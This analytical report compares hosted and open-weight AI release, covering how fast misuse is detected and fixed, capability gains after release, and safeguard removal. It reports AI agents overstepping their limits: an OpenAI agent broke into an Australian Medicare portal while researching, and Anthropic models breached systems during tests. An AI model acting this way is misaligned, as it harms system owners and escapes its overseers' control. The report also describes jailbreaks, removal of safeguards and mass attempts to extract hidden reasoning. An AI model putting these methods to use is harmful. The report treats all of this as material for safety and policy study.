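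The theft figure is probably too pessimistic, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. All these percentages are invented, but hesitation by the host could plausibly reduce hosting's advantage as much as theft does. A developer can also fix hesitation more easily, by announcing before launch which kinds of warning would make it suspend the model and for how long.

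## How long misuse lasts before it is found and stopped

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak, but people who misuse a model don't report it, so the host usually has to find the misuse itself before it can decide how to respond. In cases where companies have published enough dates to calculate the delay, finding a problem took between three days and nearly eight weeks. Some banned users returned within days.

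### The stages of the exposure window

The exposure window opens when people get access to a model and closes when misuse of a missed capability has effectively stopped.

| Stage | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| First misuse | The host can delay it by vetting customers and filtering requests | The developer can only rely on safeguards that users can remove |
| Detection | The host can search its logs | The developer depends on victims, researchers or police to notice |
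| Diagnosis | The host can see what the model did and look for other accounts doing the same | Anyone can test the weights, but nobody has the misusers' records |
| Fix | The host can change the filters, the instructions or the model | The developer can retrain the model |
| Fix in force | The host applies the change to everyone | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Return by another route | The host can watch for banned users' new accounts | Misusers never lose access in the first place |

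A host controls most of what happens between the first attempt at misuse and the ban. It has much less control over when that attempt comes or where the banned user goes next, which may be a competitor's service. It also cannot see everything, because some customers have agreements under which nobody keeps their prompts and answers.

The total duration of misuse is the sum of the delays in finding and stopping it, so the longest delay matters most. If detection takes two months, cutting the repair time from two days to two hours barely shortens the total.

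### Cases with known dates

Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves. Those for the faulty GPT-4o update are from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and those for the espionage campaign are from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The customer cases from 2026 come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which was released on 10 September and covered the same day in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026). The source for the Medicare breach is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

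| Case | Who was responsible | Known dates | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, through a faulty update | Rollout began 24 April 2025; fault clear 27 April; rollback complete about 29 April | 3 days to detect, 5 in all |
| Espionage campaign | Customers | Detected mid-September 2025; start date not published | About 10 days of investigation and bans after detection |
| Attacks with a stolen access key | Criminals | Anthropic's 2026 report gives only the duration | About 3 weeks of use |
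| Hacktivist campaign | One person with stolen keys | Spring 2026 | About a month of use |
| Bird flu research | A customer | Discovered May 2026 | Several weeks of use |
| Platform for virologists | Customers | Banned May 2026 | Back within days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's own agent | Breach 19 June 2026; documented by 12 August; reported 10 September; portal offline 15 September | Up to 54 days to detect, 83 to report, 88 until the portal closed |
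| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's own models | Earliest in April 2026; disclosed 30 July | 3 to 4 months to disclosure |

The GPT-4o update is the closest of these to a missed capability, because OpenAI tested the model and did not catch the fault. OpenAI says its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

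The fault was clear by the Sunday after launch. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fault reached a great many people in only five days.

The flattery was unusually easy to detect because it showed up in ordinary conversations and irritated users were likely to complain. Somebody who gets useful help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet, so five days is a poor guide to how quickly a host would notice a missed capability of that kind.

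### Misuse by customers

In the espionage case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a handful of them. The group disguised its purpose well enough to start the attack, and was detected only because the attack was sustained. Anthropic doesn't give a date for the first misuse, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

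After detecting the group, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By comparison, in one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude needed only one to four hours to find a weakness in a target, write code to exploit it and look around inside. The group also seems to have passed its access to victims' systems to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not have ended that access. Anthropic notified affected organisations during the investigation but did not publish its account until 13 November, about two months after detection.

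Stolen access keys make misuse harder to detect, because a key identifies a paying customer's software to the host and an attacker's requests appear to come from that customer. Anthropic found that associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In one break-in, the same criminal network used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

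Misuse that takes a long time to stop does less damage when the harm comes late. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites before Anthropic removed its account. Measured by articles written, the misuse went on for a long time, but Anthropic found little sign that real people were reading them and stopped it before it built an audience. The company hosting a model can see propaganda while someone is still writing it, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once it is in circulation.

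The biological cases are harder to interpret. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters immediately blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. It took a follow-up investigation to discover that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so the intervals show how long potentially dangerous research continued with Claude's help. Any actual weapons work may have lasted much less time.

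The platform's operator regained access within days of Anthropic's bans, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. It also set up the platform to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic attributes the banned accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of training its own models on Claude's answers.

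Returns like these can cancel most of the benefit of a ban. Suppose a banned user returns three days after each ban and the host takes 21 days to find them again. The user then has access for 21 days out of every 24, or 88% of the time. Over five years, they would have about 4.4 years of access, not much less than the five years they would have with open weights. If the host found them again in three days, they would have access half the time.

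This calculation assumes that the capability is still available when the user comes back. But a host can also change the filter or the model so that nobody can get the dangerous help from any account. For determined misusers, hosting's advantage depends much more on these changes than on bans.

### Developers' own agents

An agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as browsing websites or running code. When a developer's agent breaks into somebody's system during a test or a training run, the developer already has the logs and controls the machines, so it can stop the agent at once, with no customer to ban. The break-in should also be easier to detect than misuse by a customer, but the Medicare case suggests that detection can still be slow if nobody is watching.

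OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into another agency's portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in California). It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

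An OpenAI agent's break-in to an Australian government health portal took perhaps an hour. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The Australian government had not noticed it either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

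OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI's agent was no longer the problem by then, but for 34 days after OpenAI documented the break-in, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

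The dates for Anthropic's test breaches are less precise. The earliest breach happened in April 2026, and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so detecting the earliest one took at most three to four months.

These cases are weak evidence about how fast hosts find misuse by customers, because an agent in a test doesn't open new accounts after a ban, and a developer may watch its own experiments less closely than its public service. But they do show that complete records aren't enough, because someone or something still has to search them in time.

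### How fast developers repair safeguards

Developers rarely publish how long they take to repair a safeguard after someone reports a way around it. The three weeks between Amazon's warning about Fable 5 and the model's return with a new filter are a poor measure of repair time, since Anthropic was also negotiating with the government. The GPT-4o update shows that a host can partly fix a problem within hours of recognising it, at least when new instructions to the model are enough.

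Someone who reports a weakness in an open-weight model may not get an answer. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting past the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 and told Moonshot about it. Mindgard had not heard back by the time CBS News published its story. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could have helped only the people who use the model through its own servers.

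A fix also works only until someone finds a way around it. Anthropic hides Claude's full internal reasoning so that competitors can't easily train their models on it. The company describes a laboratory that tried to extract that reasoning with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

A search that large can succeed even when safeguards block almost everything. Suppose each technique has a 1-in-10,000 chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 12,000 techniques works is then about 70%. Real techniques resemble one another, so their results are not independent, but an attacker who can automate the search doesn't need good odds on each attempt. A host could detect the search itself, since 12,000 unusual requests are easier to spot than one.

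Stronger safeguards can still make attackers give up on a model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but abandoned the attempt because of the safeguards. Its staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protection. If this account of a competitor is right, Anthropic's stronger safeguards shortened the exposure window for its best model, but the abuse continued on other models.

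### Published patches and installed patches

Software companies have had trouble with old copies of their programs for decades, because a patch for a flaw protects only the people who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the malicious program WannaCry used that flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

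The Medicare portal was easier to shut down because the only copy was on its owner's servers. The agency closed it to everybody less than six days after receiving OpenAI's email. The developer of a hosted AI model can cut off access in the same way.

A published patch can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic describes opportunistic criminals who race to exploit recently patched flaws and now use AI to scan for vulnerable systems and break in faster. Owners who are slowest to install a patch may therefore be in more danger after it is published than before.

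If an open-weight model gives bad medical advice and its developer publishes a corrected version, users who don't hear about it will go on getting bad advice from the old version, even though they would benefit from updating. Attackers who use a dangerous capability have a reason not to update, because they would lose that capability, and they can learn from the developer's announcement which version to keep.

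If 90% of an open model's users install a corrected version within a month, that ends most of the harm from a fault that hurts the users themselves. But the harm may hardly fall when the fault is a capability that helps attackers, since the attackers will be among the other 10%.

### The misuse that nobody has found

The table includes only problems that somebody detected. Misuse that nobody has found has no end date and can't be included, so the listed cases are likely to be the shorter ones.

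The distortion can be large for new models. Suppose a company released a model eight months ago, new cases of misuse have begun at a steady rate since, and the company takes a year on average to find each one. If each case has the same chance of being discovered every day, the company would have found only about 27% of them by now. Those cases would have lasted 2.4 months on average before discovery, so a reader who saw only them would conclude that the company finds misuse five times faster than it does.

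Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has identified, and are not typical. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had dangerous uses. A search like this can find activity that automatic alarms missed, but only in records the host has kept.

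In the earlier comparison between hosting and publishing, a host finds and stops misuse in about five weeks. That assumption is plausible for misuse that hosts have found, since the customer cases with known durations lasted a month or less, or "several weeks". Five weeks is probably too short as an average for all misuse, because some cases go undetected and some people come back after they are stopped.

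Hosts could more reliably measure how quickly they find and stop misuse by paying outside testers to imitate misusers without warning the staff who monitor the service. They would know when each test began and how many tests their staff missed. Developers can't run this test on open weights because they can't see how people use downloaded copies.

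## How missed capabilities are discovered once weights are public

Testers can only measure what a model does with the prompts, software and training they give it. After a developer publishes the weights, other people can keep trying new prompts, software and training for years without the developer seeing what they do. They may bring out a dangerous ability that nobody could have found before release.

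### Getting more from the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to estimate these gains. They reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools like a web browser, software that lets the model work in several steps, and picking the best of many attempts. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute needed to get the same result. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, they ran no new experiments, and the models they covered are now obsolete.

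More recent tests show how much a model's score depends on how people use it. In July 2026, US government testers assessed Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 using a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers to mathematics questions. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Letting a model work for longer also helps. In Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.3 completed 31.4% of tasks when it wrote about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task, and 34.5% when it wrote about 75,000.

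People can also combine separately released models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a security flaw by itself. Two open models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1, tended to approach the scenarios differently, and together they matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.7. The pair had twice as many tokens as either model alone, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. Even so, a developer that tests only its own model will not see what that model adds to another developer's model.

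Some improvements depend on things that don't exist yet when the weights come out. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues improved an open model's mathematics using worked answers from a Google model that came out after the open model did. The open model's developer could not have tested for this improvement before releasing it.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a large gain on weights that were already public comes from Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai states in both its documentation and its model card that the two models share a base model, the network produced by the long first stage of training. It attributes all the improvement to post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains the network to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

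| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete complex jobs at a computer's command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Carry out long software engineering tasks | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| CyberGym | Trigger flaws in software whose code it can read | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn real flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Complete attacks within six hours | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |

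Z.ai got these gains by training the model in simulated workplaces, where it received a reward for completing a task. Some of the tasks would take an experienced engineer several days. Training the model to find security flaws also led it to plan complete attacks stage by stage, which Z.ai had not expected.

The scores need some caution, because Z.ai ran most of the tests itself and had a product to sell. The sixfold rise on Terminal-Bench 3.0 also depends on the choice of test, since on the easier version 2.1 the score rose only from 81.0% for GLM-5.2 to 88.2% for GLM-5.3. A high CyberGym score also doesn't mean a model will find many new flaws in real software. The software company noze points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for such flaws, human review reduced 759 crashes to nine confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities. However, the independent firm Artificial Analysis also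 found a clear improvement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the firm's general index, seven points more than GLM-5.2.

Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, post-training seems to have improved what the model could do with its knowledge much more than the knowledge itself. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that the score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, rose from 40.5% to 42.3%, though the comparison is rough because the first figure comes from Z.ai and the second from Artificial Analysis. With tools, the score rose from 54.7% to 62.5% in Z.ai's tests. If this pattern is general, a missed capability is more likely to emerge later when the model already has the facts and only lacks the skill to use them over many steps. A model's lack of facts isn't much reassurance either, since a user can look them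 up and paste them in.

### The verdict on GLM-5.2

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 37 days before GLM-5.3's launch. It concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were probably the highest of any open model at its release, similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and significantly below those of the strongest closed American models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

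This still looks like an accurate description of the files that CAISI downloaded, but it was far too low as an estimate of what somebody could eventually do with them. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is close to CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, though the two are not strictly comparable. Z.ai's settings had also given GLM-5.2 a score three points higher than CAISI's.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British testers at AISI warned that they had probably slightly underestimated open models because they made no special effort to draw out each model's best performance. They also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long job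 going. Z.ai designed its next round of training to fix the second kind of weakness.

Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would probably not have exposed the hidden ability. CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place, but the model never refused to continue in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. The low score therefore seems to reflect what the model could do at the time, and raising it took more training.

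Even the ranking of open models changed. CAISI found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, with a score of 32%, so a regulator comparing the two in July would have considered Kimi K3's weights more dangerous. By mid-August, a model built from GLM-5.2's base had scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3. Somebody may also build a stronger model from Kimi K3.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it through fine-tuning. By that standard, GLM-5.2's cyber rating in June should have been at least as high as the one GLM-5.3 received in August. Evaluators can't account for such later gains by doubling every score, because the gains were too uneven, ranging from seven points on CyberGym to thirty on ExploitBench. Developers can get a better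 estimate by training their own model toward misuse before release, but only with the methods they know about at the time.

### What an outsider would need

Most people who downloaded GLM-5.2 could not have repeated the work of Z.ai, the large AI company that made it, but some of what they would have needed was public. The licence let anyone modify the finished model. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai also publishes its training software, and *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on an earlier model in the family, describes the training methods.

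Hardware is the first obstacle. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, so its files take up 1.5 terabytes at full precision. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which isn't enough to load them. Retraining all the parameters usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 12 terabytes in total. That requires at least 86 H200s, not counting the memory needed for working data. Some methods need less hardware because they train only a small set of added parameters. It is unknown whether these would have produced gains like GLM-5.3's, and neither Z.ai's documentation nor its model card gives the amount of compute Z.ai used.

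The practice tasks may be harder to get than the chips. Z.ai did not release its tasks. It used AI agents to build them and other agents to check that each task was solvable and that the model couldn't earn the reward by cheating, but the process still needed a meaningful amount of human work.

The Z.ai and Concordia AI framework sorts potential misusers into four groups:

- *Ordinary users* run the model as they find it, with jailbreaks that other people have published.
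- *Skilled developers* can fine-tune or edit a model on a single server with public tools.
- *Professional teams* can retrain the whole model and build software around it.
- *Well-resourced actors* have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's.

Probably only the last group, which includes rival AI companies and some governments, could have repeated the whole GLM-5.3 project. But an attacker doesn't need a model that is better at programming overall. A professional team might greatly improve one narrow skill for much less, and could then publish the result for ordinary users to download. The framework therefore warns against assessing each group separately.

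It was also easier to wait 73 days after GLM-5.2's release and download the stronger GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had already trained, than to train GLM-5.2 further. So the hidden ability in GLM-5.2 probably did little harm of its own. It would have mattered much more if Z.ai had decided in August that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to publish, because anyone able to train GLM-5.2 further would still have had access to its weights.

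### What anyone can see of open-weight use

If somebody does find a dangerous ability in a published model, other people may learn of it only through scattered signs.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Roughly how much interest there is in a model | Who has it, and whether they ever ran it |
| Public derivatives | Modified versions that people choose to share | Anything people keep to themselves |
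| Records of companies that host the model | What their own customers ask for | Everyone using their own hardware |
| Incident reports | Misuse that a victim or investigator noticed and traced to AI | Misuse nobody noticed, or nobody connected with a model |
| Captured malware | Which model the program contacts | Programs that a model helped to write beforehand |

GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face illustrates the first two rows. On 6 September, nine days after Z.ai published the weights, the page showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Fewer people than that must have downloaded the model, since automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. Still, there were roughly 10,000 downloads for each modified version shared, so the shared versions are very little evidence of what the downloaders did.

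Incident reports are also hard to interpret. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the description alone doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model.

Malware that contacts a model while it runs leaves better evidence. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a malicious program that used an open Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands to run on infected computers. Hugging Face was hosting the copy it used and could have cut off its access. A month later, the security firm ESET found ransomware designed to get its code from one of OpenAI's open models, running outside OpenAI's control. ESET had the program itself but first took it for a criminal's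 work, when it was a prototype by researchers at New York University.

The framework calls monitoring after release underdeveloped, but suggests some indirect methods. Companies that host similar models can look for new kinds of abuse among their own customers, on the assumption that people with downloaded copies are trying the same things. Developers can also build identifying marks into a model or its output, but these are harder to preserve when users can alter the weights.

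### Counts of modified models

The best-publicised figures are for models whose safeguards have been removed. The Financial Times investigated these models with Alice, an AI security company. The Irish Times' version of the story, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, includes figures from the creator of one removal tool, who claims that people have used it to create more than 3,500 such models and have downloaded them 13 million times. NPR found over 6,000 modified models on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. CBS News later counted more than 8,000.

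These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. They also count files rather than distinct dangers, because people may publish one model in many sizes and formats. Still, the rise from 600 to 6,000 is good evidence that removing safeguards has become much easier. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tool's author told the newspaper that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that a version without safeguards will be available the same day.

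None of these figures measures harm. The modified models in the Financial Times' tests responded to questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, but a response can be wrong or useless. CAISI's biology test has a similar limit, since it scores whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is accurate. Removing refusals also adds no new ability, so a model that was poor at virology before it was modified is still poor at it afterward.

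The counts also don't show what people use the models for. NPR found several people on X who said they used modified models to make pornography, and somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. A member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls was told about the removal tool. But models that don't refuse are also useful to security researchers, and police can use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Nobody has the data to tell whether one download in 100,000 leads to serious misuse, which would mean 130 cases from 13 million downloads, or one in 100 million, which would probably mean none.

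### Many examiners and permanent copies

Supporters of openness can reply that outsiders find good uses, faults and dangers sooner when many of them can examine a model. GLM-5.2 gives them some support. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results on the model's cyber capabilities or safeguards, but outsiders quickly supplied some. Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) covered tests by two security firms, Semgrep and Graphistry. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on Semgrep's test of finding one common type of website flaw, ahead of two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code. Graphistry found that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 investigation problems, the most of any open model the firm tested.

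CAISI then found that the model would help develop attacks as long as they weren't described in openly malicious terms, and that it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so it did not have to trust that Z.ai's service worked the same way for testers as for other users. Semgrep and Graphistry, by contrast, could probably have done similar tests through a hosted service.

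However, none of these four evaluations, including AISI's, uncovered what GLM-5.2's base could do after more training; Z.ai did. A small team can run a benchmark in a few days, but a serious attempt to train new abilities into a model of this size takes computing power and staff that few independent examiners have. Even a large number of volunteers trying different prompts on their laptops may miss an ability that only expensive training brings out.

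Flaws can stay hidden for years in code that anyone can read, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on outside examiners. Some of the 2,436 flaws that Z.ai and its partners reported were in the Linux kernel, which is open source. SemiAnalysis quotes the company as saying that the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average, and that the oldest dated from 1981. The figures are Z.ai's own, but people have found long-hidden flaws in widely read code before.

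Outside researchers who find a dangerous ability in public weights before attackers do can't remove the copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose attackers working by themselves would take a year on average to discover a hidden ability, whether the model is hosted or open. If the model is hosted and the researchers examining it also take a year on average, they find the ability first half the time, and the host can then block it for everyone. If the weights are public and researchers work ten times as fast, they find it first ten times out of eleven, after about five weeks on average. But the ability stays available, and attackers have a 99% chance of finding it within five years.

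In this example, openness gives defenders an early warning. If the researchers keep the details private, defenders have a year on average before attackers catch up. That may be plenty of time to repair software but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine. If the researchers publish everything at once, defenders lose that head start. Alice, for instance, shared its findings with the Financial Times without first notifying Meta, Google or GitHub. In ordinary software, the finder of a flaw tells the manufacturer first so that it can prepare a patch. But the developer of an open model can change only its next release, so it may be more useful to first tell those who could block the misuse elsewhere, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software or the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

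## Whom withholding weights delays

When a developer keeps its weights private, attackers may still soon get a comparable model from someone else. If they do, withholding the weights has only delayed them. The delay varies by group, so the same decision could mean a year's wait for a hospital's security staff and a month's wait for a foreign intelligence service.

States and well-funded criminal groups have the most ways to get around a developer's refusal to publish weights. They can steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or train their own model. Some may already have an equivalent model.

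Casual misusers have few of these routes. They can try to trick a hosted model, but otherwise they have to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a good enough model. Withholding weights therefore tends to delay them the longest.

Ordinary defenders, such as a hospital's IT staff or the volunteers who maintain free software, can use the hosted model for most of their work from the day it launches. Withholding the weights delays them only if they can't afford the hosted model, can't send their data to another company, or need help that the host's filters block. In those cases they would probably have to wait, because they are unlikely to steal the weights or open thousands of fraudulent accounts.

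### A model of unequal delay

Commey's preprint models this comparison mathematically. Each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute, and its chance of getting one is the same every week until it does. A group with rate $\lambda$ waits $1/\lambda$ years on average. The rates for independent routes add up, so a state with a rate of 0.5 for theft and 0.5 for its own research waits one year on average. Commey starts with rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

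To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time that each one has a substitute while the original weights stay private. Later years count for less, at a discount rate $\rho$:

$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda + \rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.35$, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Since $A$ always rises with $\lambda$, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. But it still delays the adversaries, by about a year on average with these values.

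A regulator may care more about a fixed date. If publication makes the model usable at once, it adds the following to a group's expected capability after $t$ years:

$$q e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $q$ is how useful the model is to the group, and $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. Suppose $t$ is one year, $q$ is 1 for both sides, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. Publication adds 0.82 to the adversaries' expected capability but only 0.22 to the defenders', because most defenders would have found a substitute within the year anyway and most adversaries would not. If the rates were swapped, the gains would be too.

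Publication can help adversaries more than defenders even when adversaries find substitutes faster, because a model can be more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's cases, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Adversaries then gain 0.68 from publication and defenders gain 0.61. Casual misusers, who find substitutes at a rate close to zero, gain nearly the full value of the model.

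### The four policies

The full model weighs these gains against misuse by casual users, the ordinary benefits of access, and a separate one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. It compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with removable safeguards | 43.6% |
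| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Only hosts the model or vets its users | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access won in only 7.7% of settings when Commey narrowed the input ranges, and in 32.3% when Commey widened them, almost the same as the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights.

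The ranking depends heavily on the values assumed for casual misuse. Controlled access wins in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest. Every setting in the main design also assumes that open weights bring larger everyday benefits than controlled access, so a reader who doubts that assumption has little reason to accept the ranking.

The cost of irreversible losses is the input closest to the problem of missed capabilities. Commey sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and zero for controlled access. With the other inputs at their starting values, working through the formulas shows that controlled access beats immediate safeguarded release once this cost exceeds about 0.73, and beats the defenders-first policy once it exceeds about 1.2. The cost goes up to only 0.65 in the main design and 0.90 in the widest. Someone who thinks a missed capability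 could lead to an engineered pandemic would probably choose a much higher figure, and the published shares are of little use for that case.

The model also assumes that groups find their substitutes independently. But when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. After such a release, the groups differ mainly in how quickly they can use the files. Commey tests these differences in speed separately. With the other inputs at their starting values, he finds that immediate safeguarded release beats the defenders-first policy only when defenders put the weights to use faster than sophisticated adversaries do.

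### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed models and the open models that match them is the best available guide to how long people who depend on public downloads must wait. AISI measured this lag for cyber skills in July 2026 by giving models 70 short tasks, in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, and having them attack simulated company networks. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, has results for general ability and cyber skills. Anthropic has also estimated the lag, according to Converge Digest.

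| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Best open models with best closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |
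| Anthropic, advanced cyber skills | Open models with leading closed models | 7 to 10 months |

AISI's internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the tests used only a few simulated networks, with no defenders trying to stop the attack. Epoch AI's general result is an average over models whose scores are uncertain. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and the closed model GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, but their confidence intervals overlap.

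Which model comes out ahead can depend on the test. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 led the best American models on CyberGym but trailed them on ExploitBench. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from companies hosting open models badly, which would lower those models' scores on the private benchmarks.

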